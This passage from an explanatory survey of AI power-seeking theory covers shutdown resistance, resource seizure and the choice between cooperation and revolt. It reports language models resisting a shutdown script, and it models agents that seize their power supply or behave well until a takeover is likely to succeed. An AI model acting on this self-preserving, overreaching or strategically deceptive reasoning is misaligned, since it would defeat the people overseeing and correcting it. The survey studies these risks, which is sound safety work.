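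The vote could still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with the relabelled values, but Thorstad also doubts that. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his upbringing and moral understanding make that swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder increases the number of relabellings under which he would commit a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. He expects that such swaps would also be unlikely for a superintelligent agent with even a moderate ability to learn morality from imperfect training.

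Turner and colleagues agree that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's example is strongest where designers can test the relevant choice in training, as parents and teachers can test ordinary honesty. It is weaker for choices that never come up in training, such as whether to accept shutdown when the agent could prevent it. The theorems don't show how well moral learning carries over to such cases.

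### Which choices random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and uses decision theory to find which choices they favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. Thorstad reports a third bias, towards keeping options open, but none of the three is a bias towards acquiring resources.

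Chance can affect how likely a choice is to be best. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome D or a fair coin toss between B and C, and the utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The coin toss is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, rather than 1/3, because the average of two draws is less likely to be very high than a single draw.

The bias towards keeping options open comes from the number of plans each first step allows. If we ignore the corridor's rewards, each of the robot's ten plans is equally likely to be best. Nine of them begin by entering the corridor, so the best plan is much more likely to begin that way. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that this bias can conflict with the bias against chance, since an action that leaves more choices for later also makes the future less predictable. He had no idea which bias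 would be stronger in a particular decision.

According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans may reduce an agent's options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. This depends on the circumstances, since an agent that people are about to shut down would lose far more options by doing nothing than by disempowering them.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in the idea without relying on discounted rewards. He describes Turner and colleagues' agents as maximising a discounted sum, which fits their results for γ below 1 but not Theorem 6.13. In his own decision trees, only final outcomes have utility, so he needs no discount factor. He assumes that an agent's utility function is random in the weak sense that it favours no outcome in advance, could be almost anything, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything.

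Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney compares options by relabelling. If one option offers a relabelled copy of every lottery that another does, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. But having extra lotteries as well doesn't always make it more likely. Consider these three lotteries:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Going down, first choice | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
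| Going down, second choice | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers the same lottery as going up, but with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus another lottery. Even so, an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it has the opposite preference, so the two choices are equally likely. Tarsney proves that the more powerful option is strictly more likely to be chosen if its set of lotteries extends the other option's relabelled set in every direction.

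His proof that no complete ranking by power can always predict an agent's choice uses a case like this one. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. So the result of even a vote over relabelled goals can depend on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

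Tarsney thinks such cases limit how well power predicts an agent's choices, but less so if the agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better than that, so most would accept considerable sacrifices or risks to get it. His results predict much less in a world of many strong agents, where nobody can come close to absolute power.

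Tarsney also accepts that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If a group of friends will all accept anyone's choice of pizza toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney mostly leaves open how much more likely a random agent is to choose more power over less, but he says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be worrying. He acknowledges that his theorems don't establish that real agents' goals are anything like random.

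### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume optimal policies, but few learned policies are optimal. An agent that can't find the best policy may have less use for a state with many options. Their example is a state where only two of a vast number of actions lead to special outcomes. An agent that acts by trial and error will almost never find those two actions, so it may have more real control in a state with fewer outcomes if those are easy to reach.

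Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes according to an adjustable parameter, and call it retargetable if changing the parameter can redirect it from one set to the other. For example, a procedure might take a number from 1 to 6 and choose A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any other redirects the procedure from A to B, so it chooses B for five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

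In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that useful training methods are often retargetable, and that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. Retargetability doesn't require a particular discount factor, but a short-sighted agent may still not be retargetable. For example, if the parameter is a reward function and γ = 0, changing the reward for a distant room doesn't affect whether the robot enters the corridor.

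Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training with different rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, so that most settings would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they prove and needs its own argument.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. This partly answers the complaint that arbitrary relabellings ignore how agents get their goals. Thorstad replies that their work, like the theorems it builds on, is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not pursuing power over people.

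## Would discounting or bounded utility remove the incentive to seize resources?

Designers who want an agent to leave resources alone can make it discount later utility or limit how much utility it can gain, without changing what it cares about. Both changes make some seizures unattractive but don't affect others.

### The discount threshold

Suppose seizing some resources costs an agent C units of utility now and brings it b more at every later step. With a discount factor γ and an endless future, the gain is worth b(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = bγ/(1 − γ). This exceeds C when

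γ > C/(C + b).

Without discounting, as before, the seizure pays whenever the number of later steps, T, is more than C/b.

| Cost now (C) | Gain per later step (b) | Pays with discounting if γ is above | Pays without discounting if T is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 carries out the first two seizures and refuses the last three. Even a very impatient agent gains from a seizure that requires no sacrifice and brings a benefit at the next step.

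Delay raises the threshold. If C and b are both 1, γ must be above about 0.835 when the gain starts after 10 steps instead of one, and above about 0.967 when it starts after 100. In the earlier example where a bridge uses up a whole forest, the agent loses 1 per step from the moment it fells the trees and gains 1.5 per step from two steps later. With an endless future, felling the trees is worthwhile when 1.5γ² is above 1, so γ must exceed √(2/3), or about 0.816. If the gain started after 100 steps, the threshold would be about 0.996.

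Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems still hold with discounting, with small changes to Theorems 2 and 3. Theorem 1 holds for every γ, for the same reason as without discounting, and Theorem 2 holds if u is defined as the best discounted total elsewhere. In Theorem 3, the allowance for damage to the region becomes Δγ/(1 − γ), which is 9Δ for γ = 0.9 and 99Δ for γ = 0.99. Discounting only changes which resources are useful enough to meet the theorems' conditions.

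So discounting deters seizures that are slow or require a large sacrifice, but not quick ones that require little. That's a problem for designers, because the amount an agent must give up to seize resources, C, depends partly on how capable it is. If better technology reduces C from 100 to 1, the threshold falls from 0.990 to 0.5, and a discount factor between those values restrains the weaker agent but not the stronger one. If the seized resources also compound, as the farmer's grain did, γ has to offset their growth too.

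The length of a time step also matters. With γ = 0.99, the weight on future utility halves every 69 steps, which is just over a minute for a machine that acts once a second and about ten weeks for one that acts once a day.

Heavy discounting can even encourage an agent to seize resources. Suppose an agent can grab resources worth 10 now, but people will retaliate and cost it 1 at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, the grab pays off if γ/(1 − γ) is below 10, or γ is below about 0.909. An agent that doesn't discount would leave the resources alone if more than ten later steps remain.

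### Patience and the shutdown button

An agent that people shut down loses whatever it could have achieved later, so staying in operation is worth more to a patient agent. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a theorem about this that doesn't require the agent to add up utilities or to discount at a fixed rate. He assumes that a number measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step, and he places four conditions on its preferences:

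- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Its preferences are complete, so it never finds two options incomparable.
- It is indifferent between two histories with the same utility at each step and the same time of shutdown, if any. Thornley calls this Pareto Indifference.

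The theorem also requires patience. In a history where a patient agent earns i at one step and j at a later one, it would give up some amount e at the earlier step to gain ke at the later one. It would also turn down an extra e at the earlier step if taking it meant losing le at the later one. The more patient the agent is, the smaller k and l can be.

Now suppose people may shut the agent down just before it earns j. Completeness means that the agent either likes carrying on at least as much as shutting down, or prefers shutting down. In the first case, by transitivity, it would rather have i − e followed by j + ke than i followed by shutdown, so it would sacrifice e to stay in operation and earn the larger amount. In the second, it would rather have i followed by shutdown than i + e followed by j − le, so it would sacrifice e to have people shut it down.

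Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. If it's also indifferent between shutting down at once and shutting down after a step in which it discovers nothing, it would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and discover 101 facts there. For an agent that maximises a discounted sum, this trade requires only that γ exceed 50/101, or about 0.495. With γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts.

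The theorem compares histories rather than actions, so it shows how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid or bring about shutdown, but not that the agent could do either by making that sacrifice. How much it would sacrifice also depends on what it can still achieve. The agent in the example has no reason to sacrifice anything to reach the second step if it would discover nothing there.

Thornley thinks training impatient agents is promising, but he points out that any impatience makes an agent less useful and any patience makes it more willing to interfere with the button. An agent with no patience would maximise utility only at its next step, and he expects it would look to us as if it were "flailing wildly". Even with γ = 0.9, an agent gives a result 100 steps away less than one thirty-thousandth of the weight it gives an immediate one, so it has little reason to start a long project.

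For Thornley, the remaining question is whether people can penalize interference enough to deter the agent. If staying in operation is worth b per step, the penalty has to be at least bγ/(1 − γ). For an agent that doesn't discount and has an endless future, no finite penalty is enough. *The Law of Stop*, a 2026 paper on the governance of AI agents, draws on the same trade-off. It also points out that regulation can't exceed what engineering allows, just as no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake.

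Designers could instead train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts they could be confident that the training had worked, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. A patient agent would also have reason to spend resources looking for methods the training missed.

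Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more hopeful about agents that comply with requests. He gives the example of his dog, which drops something it has picked up on a walk when he asks, even though it would rather eat it. An agent that cared in this way about whether it had ignored a request would violate Pareto Indifference, no matter how patient it was.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that gives some evidence on this. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad adds that researchers at DeepMind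 eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to shut down. Clear instructions can therefore greatly reduce resistance. But the experiment involved no serious harm and didn't measure how much future utility a model would give up to comply, so it is weak evidence about how patient agents with much to gain would behave.

### A ceiling on the utility of each step

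Thorstad suggests repairs for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent, including bounded utility and risk aversion, but does not work out either of these. "Bounded utility" could mean several things with different effects.

Bounded utility can mean a limit on the utility of each step, such as a maximum of 1. The undiscounted total still has no upper limit, so with an endless future the agent accepts any finite loss in return for a lasting gain.

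A ceiling limits how much a seizure can add per step. If the ceiling is 1 and the agent already gets 0.99 per step, the gain b can't be more than 0.01. A seizure that requires giving up 1 unit of utility then raises the agent's discounted total only if γ is above 0.990, whatever the resources are. A ceiling and discounting together can therefore deter seizures that neither would deter alone.

A ceiling can also protect people if it applies to the agent's other goals but not to its concern for people. Suppose the other goals can never bring more than 10 per step, and the agent loses 100 per step for as long as people are powerless. If people stay powerless forever, taking their power isn't worthwhile over any horizon. But if the agent loses 100 only once and then gains 10 per step, it comes out ahead after ten steps.

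Thorstad distinguishes two ways an agent's values could lead it to disempower people. In "rapid swamping", the agent values achievable success in its other goals enough to outweigh the harm. In "catastrophic underweighting", it gives the harm far too little weight. A ceiling on the utility from its other goals addresses swamping but not underweighting. For example, an agent that loses only 5 units of utility per step when people are powerless will still accept that loss for a gain of 10.

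### A bounded function of the total

Another way to bound utility is to apply a function to the total at the end. For a total S, the function

f(S) = 1 − exp(−S/10)

rises from 0 towards 1 as S grows, but never reaches 1. It always gives a larger total a higher score. If chance plays no part, the agent therefore ranks its plans exactly as it would by S. A plan that strips a forest for a total of 101 still beats one that spares it for a total of 100, although the difference in score is only about 0.000004.

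Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model involves no randomness, so this change doesn't affect which strategies are optimal for the agent. The agent's utility is already bounded, because they assume that every region has finitely many possible states. Tarsney also limits utility to between 0 and 1, and still concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek power. Bounding utility is therefore not enough to answer either argument.

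A bounded function does change the agent's choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain total of 10 and an even chance of 100 or 0. The gamble has an expected total of 50, so an agent that maximises the expected total takes it. Under f, the certain total scores 1 − exp(−1), or about 0.632, and the gamble scores about 0.5. An agent that maximises the expected value of f therefore takes the certain total, and would accept the gamble only if it had a better than 63.2% chance of winning.

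Not all risk aversion comes from a bounded function. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which Thorstad cites, an agent can be cautious by giving less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. One such agent squares the probability of winning, so an even chance counts as a quarter. The following table compares the chance of success each agent needs before it gives up a sure 10 for a prize, if failure leaves it with 0:

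| | Prize of 100 | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Squared probability | 31.6% | 10% | 1% |
| Bounded function f | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The agent that squares probabilities will still take the gamble if the prize is large enough. The agent with the bounded function will take it only if the chance of success is at least 63.2%, however large the prize is. But neither change restrains an agent that is almost certain to succeed.

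Risk aversion can also give an agent a reason to seize control. Suppose an agent will get a total of 50 if people leave it running, but there is a 10% chance that they will shut it down at once and leave it with 0. It could remove that risk by taking over its power supply, but this would reduce its total to 40. An agent that maximises the expected total leaves the power supply alone, because 45 is more than 40. The expected value of f is about 0.894 if the agent leaves the supply alone and about 0.982 if it takes over, so a risk-averse agent that maximises expected f takes over.

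A bounded function also doesn't help to compare infinite totals. If we extend f to them, every policy with an infinite total scores 1, so these policies still tie.

### Goals that an agent can fully achieve

A bounded function such as f never reaches its upper bound, so more always adds some utility. A goal is satiable if the agent can reach the maximum, as the bridge builder from the earlier examples does with one bridge, since a second adds nothing.

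Once the agent is satiated, more resources are of no use to it, but as in Theorem 1, this doesn't guarantee restraint. If the agent is indifferent to the forest, it needs some further reason to leave the trees standing.

Uncertainty can also keep an agent from being satiated. Suppose each bridge independently has a 10% chance of collapsing, and the agent wants at least one to be standing at the end. The probability of success is 90% with one bridge, 99% with two and 99.9% with three. Each extra bridge raises that probability a little, so an agent that doesn't care about the trees will cut down all ten.

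Because the extra gains shrink so quickly, even a small reason for restraint can stop the agent early. If the agent values each standing tree at 0.05, the second bridge is worth building because it adds 0.09, but the third adds only 0.009, so the agent leaves eight trees standing. A satiable goal therefore restrains the agent much more when the agent also has some concern for the resources.

When utility accumulates over time, the demand for security can be much greater. Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of utility, the maximum, for each step a bridge stands, and the bridge has probability q of collapsing permanently after each step. The expected undiscounted total is 1/q. Reducing q from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 100 to 1,000, so the agent would give up almost 900 units of utility for the improvement. With γ = 0.9, the expected total rises only from about 9.17 to 9.91. An undiscounted agent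 can therefore already receive the maximum utility per step and still want far more resources to protect the bridge.

### Settling for good enough

An agent can also stop short of the maximum because of how it chooses. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss this as limited optimisation and trace it to Simon's satisficing. In their version, the agent carries out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold.

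This removes the pressure to take everything, but it doesn't make the agent choose a modest plan. Suppose any plan to fell at least one of the ten trees passes the threshold. There are 1,023 sets of trees the agent could fell, and only ten contain a single tree. If it picks a set at random, it fells about five trees on average. If it considers plans from smallest to largest and stops at the first that passes, it fells one. The number of trees it fells depends on how it searches, which the threshold doesn't determine.

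Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing is safe, because an agent could pass almost any threshold by building a second, powerful agent to pursue the goal, and that second agent might maximise utility without limit. Designers could tell the first agent to choose, among the plans that pass, the one that uses the fewest resources. It would then fell a single tree, but only if its measure of resource use was accurate and included whatever its machines and helpers later took.

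Despite this doubt, Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it promising to look for designs that limit how hard an agent optimises. Their theorems are about maximisers, so they don't establish whether a satisficer would seize resources. Designers who want a guarantee of restraint have to prove one separately.

### Cooperation or revolt

An agent that can seize resources only by fighting people also has to consider that it might lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the agent's choice then depends on how the expected utility of cooperation compares with that of successful and failed aggression. An agent that is unlikely to win is less of a threat because it would probably fail and has less reason to try.

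Suppose cooperation brings the agent 10 per step forever, a successful revolt brings 100 per step and a failed one brings 0. If all three payoffs start at the same time, an agent that maximises expected utility revolts when its chance of success is above 10%. Discounting doesn't change this threshold, because it multiplies all three values by the same factor.

Discounting matters if a revolt takes time. Suppose the agent gets nothing for the first 100 steps while it fights. With γ = 0.99, it needs a chance of success above 27%, and if the fight lasts 230 steps or more, revolting isn't worthwhile even if success is certain. An agent that doesn't discount and has an endless future still needs only a 10% chance, no matter how long the fight lasts.

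Shulman suggests, among other things, building systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy. This makes better use of satiation than the bridge example did. If cooperation already gives the agent everything it wants, a revolt can't improve its position, so any risk of failure is a reason to cooperate. The argument depends on people being reliable. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that they will break the agreement and leave it with nothing, a revolt with a 96% chance of success is better than cooperation.

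He also suggests that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the agent gains from cooperation and from successful aggression. If aggression could win a total of 100 and cooperation guarantees 10, an expected-total maximiser needs a 10% chance of success to justify aggression. Raising the guaranteed total to 30 raises that threshold to 30%. For an agent with the bounded function f, the same change raises the threshold from 63% to 95%. Bounded utility therefore makes a generous offer more effective, though an agent that is sure of winning still prefers 100 to 30.

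Patience also affects when an agent revolts. Suppose the earlier agent, which gets 10 per step from cooperation and 100 from a successful revolt, has a 20% chance of success now but will have a 90% chance in 100 steps. Revolting now is worth 20/(1 − γ). Cooperating until its chances improve is worth (10 + 80γ¹⁰⁰)/(1 − γ), which is more if γ is above about 0.979. A less patient agent revolts at once and probably fails, while a more patient one cooperates for 100 steps and then probably wins, so people can infer little from its good behaviour in the meantime about what it will do later. If its chances kept improving forever, an agent that didn't discount would have no best time to revolt, just as the owner of Ever Better Wine has no best day to drink it.
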